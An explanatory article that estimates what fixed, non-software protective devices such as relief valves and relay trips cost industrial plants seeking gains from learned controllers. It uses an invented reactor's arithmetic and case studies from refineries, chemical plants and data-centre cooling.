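# What hardwired protection costs plants that seek optimization gains from AI control

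## What is hardwired protection, and why might it cost anything?

Hardwired protection is equipment that stops or relieves an industrial process at a fixed limit and that nobody can change through software or over a network. Examples include a valve that excess pressure forces open and a relay circuit that cuts the power to a pump when a tank is full. Refineries, chemical works and power stations rely on such devices to prevent explosions, fires and toxic releases.

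The same plants run on control software, and companies buy better control software to make more product or burn less fuel. The newest kind, the learned controller, is trained on data or in simulation, for example by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Part of the gain expected from learned controllers comes from running closer to a plant's limits, so a limit that software cannot change may reduce that gain. The size of the reduction depends on where the limit is set and on what else would have constrained the plant.

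### An invented plant

A reactor that makes more product at higher pressure can illustrate the arithmetic. All of its figures are invented, and they are round numbers to keep the sums easy.

| Feature of the invented plant | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Reactor's rating (maximum allowable pressure) | 20 bar |
| Relief valve opens | 20 bar |
| Hardwired trip shuts the plant down | 18 bar |
| Set point | 17 bar |
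| Standard deviation of the pressure | 0.2 bar |
| Value of each extra bar of operating pressure | $1 million a year |

The set point is the pressure the controller is designed to maintain. If the fluctuations around it follow a bell curve, the pressure stays within 0.2 bar of 17 about two thirds of the time. A plant's operating margin is the distance it keeps between normal operation and a limit. Here the margin below the trip is 1 bar, or five standard deviations.

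### From the controller out to the steel

In the control loop, the innermost layer, a sensor measures the pressure, a controller compares the reading with the set point, and an actuator such as a valve moves to close the gap (Lampe and Gold, *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, 2025). Companies install process control mainly for economic reasons, according to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE therefore gives it little credit for safety. The lowest dangerous failure rate a company may claim for an ordinary controller is one per 100,000 hours, or about one every eleven years.

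If the pressure drifts too far, an alarm alerts a human operator, who must act. HSE assumes that an operator typically fails to take the right action one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred.

The next layer is the trip, an automatic shutdown when a variable reaches a fixed value. In the invented plant, the trip closes the feed valve at 18 bar, whatever the controller is doing. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, gives the order as controller, alarm, trip and relief valve, and each should act only if the one before it has failed. A demand is an event in which a protective device is really needed. Multiplying HSE's figures (one controller failure in eleven years, an operator error one time in ten) gives a demand on the trip about once a century from controller failures alone. Other causes, such as a power cut, add to that. The multiplication assumes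 that the failures are independent, which is why Gould wants the safety system to share no sensor, logic or valve with the controller.

If the trip also fails, the pressure itself forces the relief valve open and the contents escape, ideally to somewhere safe. Engineers normally set relief devices to open at the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure, according to PetroWiki, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' online reference, and the invented plant does the same.

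If the valve fails, only the steel vessel holds the pressure. Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/68/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which governs pressure equipment, a pressure-limiting device must keep the pressure from permanently exceeding the maximum allowable value. The directive allows a momentary surge of 10 per cent, which would take the invented reactor to 22 bar. HSE's *The response of large pressure vessels in the process industries* (2020), a literature review, puts the bursting pressure of an intact vessel at no less than 2.35 times its rating, or 47 bar here. The regulator's researchers did not expect damage below the pressure of the vessel's water test, which is at least 30 per cent above the rating, or 26 bar.

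Those 27 bar between rating and rupture are there to cover unknown weaknesses in the equipment, so plants should not treat them as spare capacity. The estimates assume that the owner knows the condition of the vessel, and undetected corrosion or cracks could lower the bursting pressure significantly. The researchers also could not produce a comparable figure for nozzles and bolted flanges, which may fail first.

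### Which layers can an intruder change?

A relief valve responds only to the pressure beneath it, so an intruder on the plant's network cannot send it a command. A faulty controller can affect it only by raising the pressure, which opens it. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants*, Marszal, who heads the engineering consultancy Kenexis, puts check valves (which let fluid flow one way only) and mechanical overspeed trips in the same class. His test for any safeguard is whether someone who had taken over the control system could defeat it.

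Relay circuits also count as hardwired if the whole chain is free of software. Their wiring determines their logic. Engineers can connect relays so that either of two signals causes a shutdown, or so that two out of three sensors must agree, and they generally arrange the circuit so that a loss of power shuts the plant down. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a textbook chapter, recommends relays where there are fewer than six signals and the logic is very unlikely to change. To change the logic, someone has to alter the circuit by hand at the cabinet.

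Hardwired protection can still fail if someone changes the sensor's settings. Many modern transmitters are "smart", meaning that a technician can change their measuring range electronically, and HSE warns that people do this by accident during maintenance. Suppose the transmitter that feeds the 18-bar trip sends 4 milliamps at zero pressure and 20 milliamps at 25 bar. The relay then has to open at about 15.5 milliamps. If someone extends the range to 50 bar, the current does not reach 15.5 milliamps until the reactor is at 36 bar, so the reactor is no longer protected at 18 bar even though the relay is unchanged. One of HSE's remedies is to use the transmitter in a plain analogue mode that does not allow remote setting.

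A programmable safety system is a computer whose only job is to carry out trips. It can handle far more signals than a relay circuit, and engineers can revise its logic without rewiring anything, but intruders can revise it too. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how, in 2017, attackers moved through the office and control networks of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and installed malware on its safety controllers, which gave them complete remote control of the safety system. The plant was saved partly by luck, because bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several safety controllers detected, and the plant shut itself down.

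Newer cases occurred in Poland on 29 December 2025. At two renewable energy sites, attackers logged in to digital protection relays with a default password and deleted the files that the devices needed to run, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's national cybersecurity response team. The relays shut down and would not restart. (Despite its name, a digital protection relay is a small computer and does not count as hardwired protection.) On the same day, at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people, intruders switched the process controllers to stop mode and locked them with a password. That shut down the steam turbine, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, but customers lost neither heat nor power.

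These attacks are the main reason for hardwiring, because they invalidate the assumption behind the once-a-century figure. *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattacks* (2023), a conference paper presented to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), points out that risk assessments treat the layers as independent, yet a single attack can compromise several of them. Someone who controls the network can drive up the pressure, freeze the operator's screen and disable the programmable trip within hours.

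A merely faulty controller poses a smaller problem because it cannot rewrite a programmable safety system it isn't connected to. A badly trained controller can open the wrong valve and create a demand on the trip, but a properly separate programmable trip protects against that about as well as a relay does. HSE nevertheless regards any learning system in direct control of a process as novel and in need of its own risk assessment.

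Hardwiring also doesn't stop people on site from disabling protection. AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* describes an accident at a plant where staff had put the pressure controller in manual, bypassed the high-pressure shutdown and disabled relief valves that had leaked. They did this to keep production going. The accident caused tens of millions of dollars in damage.

### Assuming that the attacker is already inside

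Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering is a method from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, that turns this reasoning into a procedure. In an early statement of the method, the laboratory assumed that an advanced attacker who targets an organisation will get in, and that no digital separation lasts. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) therefore assumes that the attacker has every password, full access to the control system and a good understanding of the process. The team using the method then ranks the worst physical outcomes, maps the systems that could produce them, works out how an attack would proceed, and looks for an engineering change that makes the outcome impossible to cause by cyber means.

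*CCE Phase 4* (Miller and Freeman, 2020) gives the example of a tank with a pump run by a programmable controller. If an overflow would be catastrophic, engineers can fit a float switch that physically disconnects the pump from its power supply when the tank is full. An attacker could still take over the controller but could no longer use it to make the tank overflow.

Most plants are more complex than a tank, and Marszal works through the example of a reactor in which a chemical feed reacts with hydrogen over several beds of catalyst. Cold hydrogen enters between the beds to carry off heat. If an intruder closes the cold hydrogen valve, the temperature climbs, the reaction speeds up and the vessel eventually melts open. Two alarms and a programmable trip guard against this, but the intruder can defeat all three. A relief valve would not help, because it relieves pressure and the problem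 is heat. A vessel with a higher temperature rating would not help either, because the runaway has no upper limit. Marszal proposes an analogue copy of the trip. A second temperature sensor in the existing fitting feeds an analogue transmitter, and a relay monitors the current and cuts the power that holds the shutdown valve open if the temperature gets too high.

The cost of such a device depends a good deal on how it relates to the controller. Lampe and Gold distinguish physical mechanisms that replace digital control, those that work alongside it as a backup, and those that act only at a boundary. The trip in the invented plant acts at a boundary, so a learned controller can vary the pressure freely below 18 bar. A mechanical regulator that replaced the controller would leave no room for optimization.

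### Four costs, and what counts as one

Miller and Freeman do not treat protection as free. They accept that a physical safeguard may sometimes be undesirable for other reasons, and they call for a thorough cost-benefit analysis before any design change. For hardwired protection, the cost side has four possible entries:

- **Lost throughput:** the limit itself sits low, and the plant makes less than it could.
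- **Wider operating margins:** operators stay further below a limit that they cannot adjust, in order to avoid touching it.
- **Nuisance trips:** the device shuts the plant down when there was no real danger. Gould points out that a safety system may act before the controller has had time to recover, and that the disruption is worst where shutdown and start-up take long.
- **Retrofit expense:** an existing plant has to pay for design, hardware, installation and perhaps a stoppage.

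A protective device costs a plant only the operation it prevents that the equipment's rating would otherwise allow. It is easy to overstate the costs described here by counting more than that. The comparison uses the rating because the 47-bar bursting pressure is a poor guide to operation.

The invented plant runs at 17 bar in a reactor rated for 20, and at $1 million a year for each bar, the gap is worth $3 million a year. By the test, the relief valve causes none of that loss, because it opens at 20 bar and the reactor may not run above 20 bar even without it. Running at a higher pressure would require a stronger reactor.

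The trip at 18 bar does cost the plant money. If it were set at 20 bar and the operators kept the same 1-bar margin, the set point could rise from 17 to 19 bar, for a gain of $2 million a year. The remaining $1 million is due to the margin, which the plant would need below any shutdown limit. Steadier control could narrow that margin without changing the trip.

Even the $2 million is a maximum. Pressure keeps rising while a shutdown valve closes, so a trip has to act somewhat below 20 bar to be useful, and relief valves can start to leak before they reach their set pressure. Moving the trip also increases profit only if the pressure limit is what holds profit back. If the cooling system can't handle the reaction above 17 bar, moving the trip gains nothing.

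A programmable trip set at 18 bar would reduce output exactly as much as a relay set at 18 bar, so hardwiring as such does not cause this loss. The relay's particular disadvantage is that nobody can raise its limit from a keyboard on days when a higher limit would be safe.

Nuisance trips and retrofit bills count in full as costs of hardwired protection, because the vessel's strength did not make either necessary. For some devices, they are the only costs. Marszal's analogue copy is set to act at the same temperature as the programmable trip beside it, so it does not reduce the plant's operating range. The owner pays only for the installation and any false shutdowns the second circuit adds.

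## How much do learned controllers gain, and does the gain come from running closer to limits?

A controller that keeps a variable steadier lets a plant run that variable closer to a limit on average without crossing the limit more often. Engineers in the 1980s used this effect to estimate what better control would be worth. Learned controllers can gain in the same way, but some of their savings don't come from running closer to limits. A controller that recovers more waste heat, for example, saves fuel whatever the trip settings are. Hardwired protection can reduce a gain only if the gain comes from running closer to a limit that the protection enforces.

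### How steadier control raises the set point

In the invented plant, the trip acts at 18 bar and the average pressure is 17 bar, which is five standard deviations below the trip. If the pressure follows a bell curve, the share of time it spends above 18 bar depends only on how many standard deviations separate the average from the trip. A steadier controller shrinks the standard deviation, so the operators can raise the average until it is again five standard deviations below the trip.

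The condition is that the gap, measured in standard deviations, stays the same:

(limit − new mean) / new standard deviation = (limit − old mean) / old standard deviation

Solving for the change in the mean gives:

shift = (1 − new standard deviation / old standard deviation) × (limit − old mean)

Muske and Finegan call this method "equal operation at the limit" in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*. It applies only where a variable has a limit and the plant makes money by getting close to that limit.

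Suppose a new controller halves the standard deviation in the invented plant, from 0.2 to 0.1 bar. The set point then shifts up by (1 − 0.1/0.2) × (18 − 17), or 0.5 bar, from 17 to 17.5 bar, which is worth $500,000 a year. The new set point is still five standard deviations below the trip, and the settings of the protective devices don't change.

The shift can't exceed the original margin, so even perfectly steady pressure would add at most 1 bar, or $1 million a year. The gain also doesn't depend on where the trip sits, as long as the margin below it is the same. With the trip at 20 bar and the set point at 19, halving the deviation would again add 0.5 bar. The low trip costs the invented plant up to $2 million a year, but it doesn't reduce the gain from steadier control.

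The formula covers only routine fluctuations. Operators also keep some margin for upsets, such as a sudden loss of cooling, and a controller that is steadier on ordinary days may be no better at handling those. If half of the 1-bar margin were reserved for upsets, halving the deviation would free only 0.25 bar.

### A test on a distillation column

Muske and Finegan compared the formula with results from a real column that separates ethanol from water. The product had to contain at least 74 per cent ethanol by weight. Exceeding that was wasteful because the aim was to recover as much ethanol as possible, and a purer product meant less of it.

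At first the operators adjusted the column's purity by hand, changing the ratio of product drawn off to feed. The controller for the pressure drop across the column was poorly tuned. The researchers then installed an ordinary feedback controller, with no learning, that used a density meter to measure the product continuously and reset the ratio automatically.

| | Manual control | Automatic control |
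| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean purity | 79.82% | 74.54% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 2.495 | 0.263 |
| Readings below the 74% limit | 4.2% | 4.3% |

The formula predicted a new mean of 74.62 per cent, within a tenth of a percentage point of the actual result. The change removed more than five points of unnecessary purity, and the column broke the limit about as often as before.

The mechanism clearly worked, but the precision of the prediction was partly luck, and Muske and Finegan do not expect it to hold in general. The distribution of purity under manual control had two humps, so it did not follow a bell curve. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would have put about 1 per cent of readings below the limit, but 4.2 per cent fell below it. Under automatic control, the bell curve gives 2 per cent and the real figure was 4.3 per cent. That last figure is also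 uncertain, because the automatic run lasted 90 minutes with a reading every two minutes, so 4.3 per cent is about two readings.

Errors of this size are tolerable for a product specification, because operators can reprocess a bad batch, but they matter more for a trip limit, because crossing it once stops the plant. How close the set point can be to a trip limit therefore depends on how often rare, large swings occur.

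The baseline was also poor. Automatic control cut the standard deviation by almost 90 per cent because it replaced hand adjustment and a badly tuned controller. The reduction should be much smaller at a plant that already has competent automatic control.

### Some of the gain needs no new controller

Plants often run further from a limit than their existing control requires. These plants could get part of the gain by changing only the set point.

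Zhao, Su and colleagues, in *LQG benchmarking for Economic Control Performance*, simulated a single control loop to separate the gain from moving the process average closer to its limit from the gain from steadier control. They compared both with the ideal gain from a process with no disturbances, which could run exactly at its limit. Moving the average while keeping the old controller captured about 30 per cent of the ideal gain, and steadier control added roughly another third. When they simulated the better controller, the two changes together delivered about 60 per cent. In a second simulation, of a distillation column, moving the average alone captured just under a quarter of the ideal gain.

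These percentages describe two made-up processes, and other plants will differ, but they are a reason to be careful with before-and-after comparisons. When a company installs a learned controller and moves its set points in the same month, the gain reported for the controller in the case study includes the effect of the new set points.

### Chemical plants and refineries

The best-known learned controller in a chemical plant runs a distillation tower at ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan. The tower purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level stable while recovering as much waste heat as possible. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, conventional control had not fully solved this problem.

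ENEOS and its supplier, Yokogawa, first trained the controller in a simulator built from plant data. For six months it only made recommendations, and operators entered by hand the ones they accepted. It then controlled the valves directly. Between 17 January and 21 February 2022 it ran the tower for 35 days with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. It has been in routine use for more than four years.

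The reported saving is about 40 per cent of the tower's steam, compared with manual control. An ENEOS manager gave the figure at Yokogawa's customer conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), who all work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, give the same number in *Smart control, real impact* and attribute the saving to better use of waste heat. They also mention more precise control of the liquid level. A steadier level may have let the tower take in more waste heat, which would be a version of the variance effect, but neither account separates the effect of the steadier level from that of better waste heat use.

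The plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic shutdowns and blocks) stayed active throughout, and fixed rules limited the controller's actions. The manager said the key principle was never to make the AI the only safety barrier. So the largest percentage saving reported for any of these process plants came with the existing protection in place.

At Evonik Oxeno, which makes 1-butene (a chemical raw material) from a mixture of very similar hydrocarbons, the software only advises operators. Engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. A dashboard now uses the models to show operators which settings would use the least energy. In *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (2026), an article in its own magazine, Evonik reports that steam use per unit of product fell by about 6 per cent in the first applications. The team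 hopes to save 9 to 18 per cent in the long term.

The company says the saving comes from avoiding unnecessary separation. Plants of this kind often separate the chemicals more thoroughly than customers require, to keep a margin on product quality, and the extra separation takes energy. The software finds the point at which the product just meets its specification. The ethanol experiment produced the same kind of gain.

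Refineries have more limits to work against. Big West Oil's refinery in Utah, which processes 36,000 barrels a day, uses controllers from the software company Imubit. Imubit trains each controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which is itself trained on years of the plant's data. Legrande, of Big West, and McCloud, of Imubit, described the results in the refining journal PTQ (2025).

Their simplest case is a debutaniser, a column that separates light hydrocarbons from gasoline. It was too small for its job and ran almost constantly near its flood point, beyond which liquid backs up and the separation deteriorates. Operators often held back to keep it stable, which restricted the larger unit upstream. The learned controller adjusts the heat at the bottom and the temperature at the top together, and throughput rose by 2 per cent.

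The other case concerns diesel, which must have a minimum flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour will ignite. Raising the flash point means leaving some saleable material out of the diesel. The refinery had kept the flash point 5 to 10°F above the specification. With the new controller it varied less, and operators lowered their target in steps until they had recovered about 4 to 5°F of that margin.

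If steadiness alone had cut the 7.5°F buffer by 4.5°F, the formula would imply a 60 per cent drop in the standard deviation. Better measurement probably explains part of the cut. Buenemann's *Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper* reports that what appears to be the same refinery had relied on imprecise laboratory samples, taken three or four times a day. The new software estimates the flash point continuously, so operators need less of a buffer against not knowing it.

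Buenemann, who works for Imubit, describes a case that comes closer to the physical limits of equipment. Operators at a refinery used to change the temperature of the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, about once a week. The learned controller changes it continuously in small steps and runs close to the constraints of the downstream equipment, within limits set by the plant's engineers. Yield improved, but the gain slowed when the feed's composition changed, and the team had to retrain the model.

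Some gains come from better timing. Catalysts lose activity as they age, and harsher conditions age them faster. *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* (Tan, 2026) describes a controller that balances extra output today against a shorter catalyst life, running the reactor harder while the catalyst is fresh and more gently later. Total yield over the catalyst's life rose by about 1.9 per cent without new hardware (PTQ, 2026). A higher trip setting would not obviously have helped, since part of the benefit came from running the reactor more gently.

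The largest sum of money so far is a forecast for the Dangote refinery in Nigeria, which can process 650,000 barrels a day and where Honeywell is installing an AI platform. African Review's *Dangote refinery targets US$60mn AI gain* gives Honeywell's preliminary estimate as more than 29 cents a barrel, or over $60 million a year at full capacity. The two figures are consistent, since 29 cents a barrel at full capacity comes to about $69 million over 365 days. Both are gross benefits, before subtracting the cost of the system.

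Imubit advertises a similar range for its controllers, 30 to 50 cents a barrel, in PCNE's *Imubit Launches Closed Loop AI Optimization Solution for Process Industry*. Both numbers come from companies that sell the software, and neither shows how much of the gain would come from running closer to limits. Honeywell's platform is meant to find bottlenecks, predict equipment problems and help operators decide faster, and avoiding a breakdown could be worth a great deal without changing any set point.

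### Data centres

The most detailed measurements come from data-centre cooling, where the limit is a temperature above which servers may be harmed. Mistakes have milder consequences than in a refinery, but the problem is similar. A conventional controller keeps the room cooler than necessary, or uses more energy than necessary to hold a given temperature, and a learned controller is meant to remove that waste.

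The field started when Google (2016) announced that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. At that stage, people carried out the system's recommendations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controlled the cooling directly. Its improvement over the historical baseline grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later.

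Gamble and Gao also acknowledge that Google accepted smaller savings by deliberately confining the system to a narrow operating range for safety and reliability. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured, and could do so without touching any hardware because the limits were set in software. Gamble and Gao don't say how much the narrow range reduced the savings.

Meta's reinforcement learning controller sets the flow of air into the server rooms. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that it used 20 per cent less fan energy and 4 per cent less water in a pilot that began at one site in 2021. The baseline was the set point that the building's ordinary control system would have chosen from a few simple inputs. Less air removes heat more slowly, so the controller probably ran closer to the temperature limit. The temperature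 stayed within the permitted range of 18 to 30°C, which did not change.

A study in a commercial data centre in China points to a different source of the gain. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on past operating data and let it run the air-cooling units in two server rooms. It never broke a temperature limit in more than 2,000 hours. The cooling units used 14 to 21 per cent less energy, relative to the servers' energy use, than under the standard controllers, which each managed a single unit.

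The controller achieved this without letting the room get warmer. In a comparison of two-day periods, the aisles that supply cold air to the servers were slightly cooler than before. The saving came from slowing the fans and opening the cold-water valves a little further. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed use a quarter of the power of one at full speed while moving about as much air. A controller that manages all the units together can exploit this. The savings were 14 to 18 per cent when the controller ran four units in a room and 20 to 21 per cent when it ran all of them.

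The percentages count the energy used by the air-cooling units but not by the chillers that supply their cold water, and the controller opened the valves wider, which drew slightly more of that water. The authors describe the effect on the chillers as marginal, but the saving for the whole cooling system is probably somewhat smaller than the headline figure.

More recent commercial results fall in a similar range. NTT reports in *AI in action saving energy cutting costs and keeping data centers cool* that its chillers used 19.1 per cent less energy in the first few months of AI-based optimization. The cooling system does not carry out the AI's suggestions if they fall outside defined ranges. FLUIX AI (2026), a vendor, let its software directly control the cooling at a data centre in Tennessee, within limits set by the operators. It announced a 6.6 per cent improvement in power usage effectiveness,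 the ratio of a site's total energy to the energy its computers use. The accompanying saving of 0.4 megawatt-hours a day, or about 17 kilowatts on average, is a modelled figure.

These systems can't be ranked by their percentages because one company counts fan energy, another chiller energy and a third the energy of the whole site. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could achieve. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the research, finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept pace with the development of algorithms.

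### Where the gains came from

The table sorts the cases by the main source of the gain. Identifying that source takes some judgement, because most accounts describe several changes at once.

| Case | Does the AI act or advise? | Main source of the gain | Limit approached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENEOS tower | Acts | Replacing manual work | None reported |
| Evonik Oxeno | Advises | Trimming a quality margin | Product specification |
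| Big West diesel | Acts | Trimming a quality margin | Flash point specification |
| Big West debutaniser | Acts | Shedding operator caution | Flooding of the column |
| Catalytic cracker | Acts | Replacing weekly manual changes | Constraints of downstream equipment |
| Ageing catalyst | Acts | Better timing | None reported |
| Meta | Acts | Trimming excess airflow | Temperature range for servers |
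| Data centre in China | Acts | Coordinating the cooling units | None |
| Dangote | Advises | Unknown (forecast) | Unknown |

About half of these gains involved running closer to a limit, which is how learned controllers are usually said to achieve them. But the limits were mostly product specifications and points where equipment stops working well. A relief valve does not affect how pure a chemical must be for a customer to accept it. The cracker comes nearest to a safety limit, and its controller worked within the engineers' existing constraints.

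None of the accounts reports that a plant had to raise a trip setting or change a relief valve to get its gain. The ENEOS case is the strongest evidence that such changes weren't needed, because the company states that the interlocks stayed active. For the other plants, the evidence is mostly that no change was reported, and a vendor's case study might omit a changed trip setting.

The cases also can't show how much more the plants would have gained with looser protection. A case study of the invented plant's new controller would correctly report a gain of $500,000 a year with every device in place, but it would leave out that the trip at 18 bar was costing the plant up to $2 million. Finding that loss requires asking which limit is reducing profit and what would happen if it moved. Companies that wanted a higher limit and decided against it are also unlikely to publish that decision.

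### What advanced process control already achieves

Many refineries and chemical plants already have advanced process control, the established model-based software that steers a plant towards its most profitable limits. It relies on the same variance effect. Muske and Finegan report that engineers planning such a project typically assume it will reduce the standard deviation by 50 per cent, and that one author claimed reductions of up to 90 per cent.

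Some engineers apply the 50 per cent to the standard deviation and others to the variance, which is its square. Halving the variance cuts the standard deviation by only 29 per cent, which in the invented plant would be worth about $290,000 a year, compared with $500,000 for halving the standard deviation.

A learned controller added after advanced process control has less left to gain. Suppose advanced process control has already halved the deviation in the invented plant to 0.1 bar, and the set point is at 17.5 bar. If a learned controller halves the deviation again, to 0.05 bar, the formula gives (1 − 0.05/0.1) × (18 − 17.5), or 0.25 bar. That is worth $250,000 a year, half as much as the first improvement.

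Vendors reply that learned controllers can do things the older software cannot. Tan, who works for Imubit, argues that advanced process control relies on linear models, in which doubling a change doubles its effect. These models poorly describe an ageing catalyst or a slowly fouling furnace. The argument is plausible for those units, and the catalyst result fits it, but it gives less reason to expect a large gain on a unit that behaves almost linearly.

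ENEOS chose its project on that basis. Its manager said the company did not want to replace conventional or advanced control where they already worked well, and looked for a process that still needed frequent attention from operators. The learned controller's 40 per cent steam saving therefore came from a process that the older methods had not handled well. Imubit's controllers often don't replace the older software either, since they can send their targets to a plant's existing advanced process control.

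The direct comparison in these studies is a small one, in which Zhan and colleagues built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit and ran their learned controller against several alternatives for six hours at each of three server loads. The alternatives included model predictive control, the method behind most advanced process control. The learned controller used the least energy relative to the servers' consumption at every load and kept the temperature within its limit throughout. Two other learning methods saved energy by letting the room get too warm.

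## How much output is lost by staying below a fixed limit?

The invented plant gives up $3 million a year by running below its reactor's rating, and $2 million of that comes from the 2 bar between the trip and the rating. That gap exists because trips and relief valves are imprecise and take time to act, so the plant could recover only part of that money by adjusting its protection.

### Why a plant can't run right up to its relief valve

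In the most common type of relief valve, a spring presses a disc onto the end of a nozzle while the process pressure pushes the disc the other way. The valve opens at its set pressure, where the two forces are equal. Below the set pressure, the force that keeps the valve tight is the difference between them:

sealing force = (set pressure − process pressure) × area of the disc

The hypothetical plant's valve has a set pressure of 20 bar. The spring has 15 per cent of its force left to seal the valve at 17 bar, 10 per cent at 18 bar and only 2.5 per cent at 19.5 bar. The seal is usually metal against metal, which needs a fair amount of force to stay tight, so the valve starts to leak before it opens, which engineers call simmer.

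The usual ceiling for operating pressure is about 90 per cent of the set pressure, or 18 bar in the invented plant. According to the valve maker Pentair's engineering handbook (2012), the American Petroleum Institute's standard leak test is normally done at 90 per cent of set pressure. Even at that pressure, the standard allows a metal-seated valve to leak a few bubbles. Boiler valves often allow operation slightly closer to the set pressure.

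A relief valve also closes at a lower pressure than it opens. Once gas starts to escape, it pushes on a larger area of the disc, which makes the valve open quickly but also holds it open after the pressure has fallen below the set pressure. The difference between the opening and closing pressures is called the blowdown, and for ordinary process valves on gas it is 7 to 10 per cent of the set pressure. The invented plant's valve would therefore close at 18 to 18.6 bar. If the plant ran at 19 bar, one brief surge to 20 would open the valve, and it would keep venting until the operators brought the pressure 0.4 to 1 bar below its normal level.

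Some valves have a fixed blowdown of 20 per cent or more. Such a valve would not close until the pressure in the hypothetical plant fell to 16 bar or lower, which is below even the plant's present set point. Pentair cautions against using such valves where the operating pressure is close to the set pressure. Other valves have an adjustable ring around the nozzle, but raising the ring to reduce simmer increases the blowdown, so adjusting it can't reduce both.

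Pilot-operated valves can run closer to their set pressure because the process pressure itself holds them shut. A small spring-loaded valve, the pilot, feeds process pressure into the space above a piston. The top of the piston is larger than the opening it seals, by about 30 per cent in many designs, so the pressure pushes down harder than up and the seal tightens as the pressure rises. At 19 bar, a 30 per cent larger area gives 5.7 times the sealing force of a spring-loaded valve with an opening of the same size. At the set pressure, the pilot vents the space above the piston and the main valve opens.

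According to Pentair, most pilot-operated valves stay tight up to 95 per cent of the set pressure, and some up to 98 per cent. In the invented plant, that would be 19 or 19.6 bar. These valves still count as hardwired protection because the American pressure vessel code requires the pilot to work from the process alone, without external power.

The loss is proportionally largest at low-pressure storage tanks, where a weight often holds the relief valve shut. Under the industry standard, these valves are tested for tightness at only 75 per cent of the set pressure. They may also need nearly double the set pressure to open fully, so engineers have to set them low. If a tank can withstand 20 millibar, the valve might have to start opening at 10 to be fully open at 20, and would be reliably tight only up to 7.5. Pentair acknowledges that this makes use of the tank less efficient. The owner must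 either run the tank at a lower pressure or pay for a stronger one.

### How the margins add up

A trip should stop the pressure from rising before the relief valve opens. The designers of the invented plant start from 20 bar and have to allow for several errors and delays, so they set the trip at 18 bar. The figures in the table are also invented.

| Reason for the distance | Bar | Cost per year |
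| --- | --- | --- |
| Relief valve may open up to 3% early | 0.6 | $600,000 |
| Pressure keeps rising while the trip acts | 0.8 | $800,000 |
| Sensor may read too low | 0.3 | $300,000 |
| Relay's setting may drift | 0.1 | $100,000 |
| Reserve for anything else | 0.2 | $200,000 |
| **Between trip and rating** | **2.0** | **$2,000,000** |
| Normal fluctuation below the trip | 1.0 | $1,000,000 |
| **Between set point and rating** | **3.0** | **$3,000,000** |

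The largest item comes from the trip's response time. Suppose the worst failure raises the pressure by 0.1 bar a second, and the sensor, relay and shutdown valve together need 8 seconds to stop the rise. The pressure then climbs another 0.8 bar after it passes 18 bar.

Engineers compare the response time with the process safety time, which is the time between a failure and the accident it would cause if the trip did nothing. In the invented plant, pressure rising at 0.1 bar a second would take 30 seconds to go from 17 to 20 bar. Gould used a dynamic simulation to make this comparison for a steam system at a British refinery. Such a simulation can show that a failure develops more slowly than the designers assumed, and so part of the allowance was unnecessary.

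Only the allowance for relay drift, which costs $100,000 a year, is specific to the hardwired circuit. A programmable trip would need the other allowances too, because it would use the same kind of sensor and close the same valve.

The table adds the allowances as if every error were at its worst at the same time. That is cautious, because an early relief valve, a low sensor reading and a drifting relay are unlikely to coincide. If the errors are independent, engineers can take the square root of the sum of their squares instead:

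√(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.68 bar, compared with 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0 bar

The trip could then move up by 0.32 bar, which is worth $320,000 a year, with no new equipment. The 0.8 bar for response time has to be added outside the square root, because the pressure rises by that much every time the worst failure occurs. The method fails if the errors share a cause. If a technician calibrates the sensor and the relay against the same faulty gauge, both will be wrong in the same direction.

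### When another limit binds first

All these prices assume that the trip is the binding limit, meaning the one that actually holds back profit. A plant can raise its pressure only as far as its lowest limit allows, so the value of moving the trip depends on the next limit above it:

gain = value per bar × (lowest limit after the change − lowest limit before it)

The trip permits a set point of up to 17 bar. Suppose a change to the trip would permit 19 bar, but the cooling system can't remove the heat of the reaction above 17.4 bar. The set point then rises by only 0.4 bar, for a gain of $400,000 instead of the $2 million that a 2 bar rise would bring.

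Economists call the value of loosening a limit by one unit its shadow price. A limit that isn't binding has a shadow price of zero, however conservative it looks. For the same reason, a bigger cooling system would waste money if the trip were holding the plant at 17 bar.

The binding limit can change with the weather. Suppose the cooling system permits 16.5 bar during four hot months and 18.5 bar for the rest of the year. In the hot months the trip doesn't reduce output, because cooling already keeps the plant below 17 bar. In the other eight months, a higher trip would let the set point rise by 1.5 bar. Averaged over the year, the gain is 1.5 × 8/12 = 1 bar, worth $1 million, or half the figure from the simple sum.

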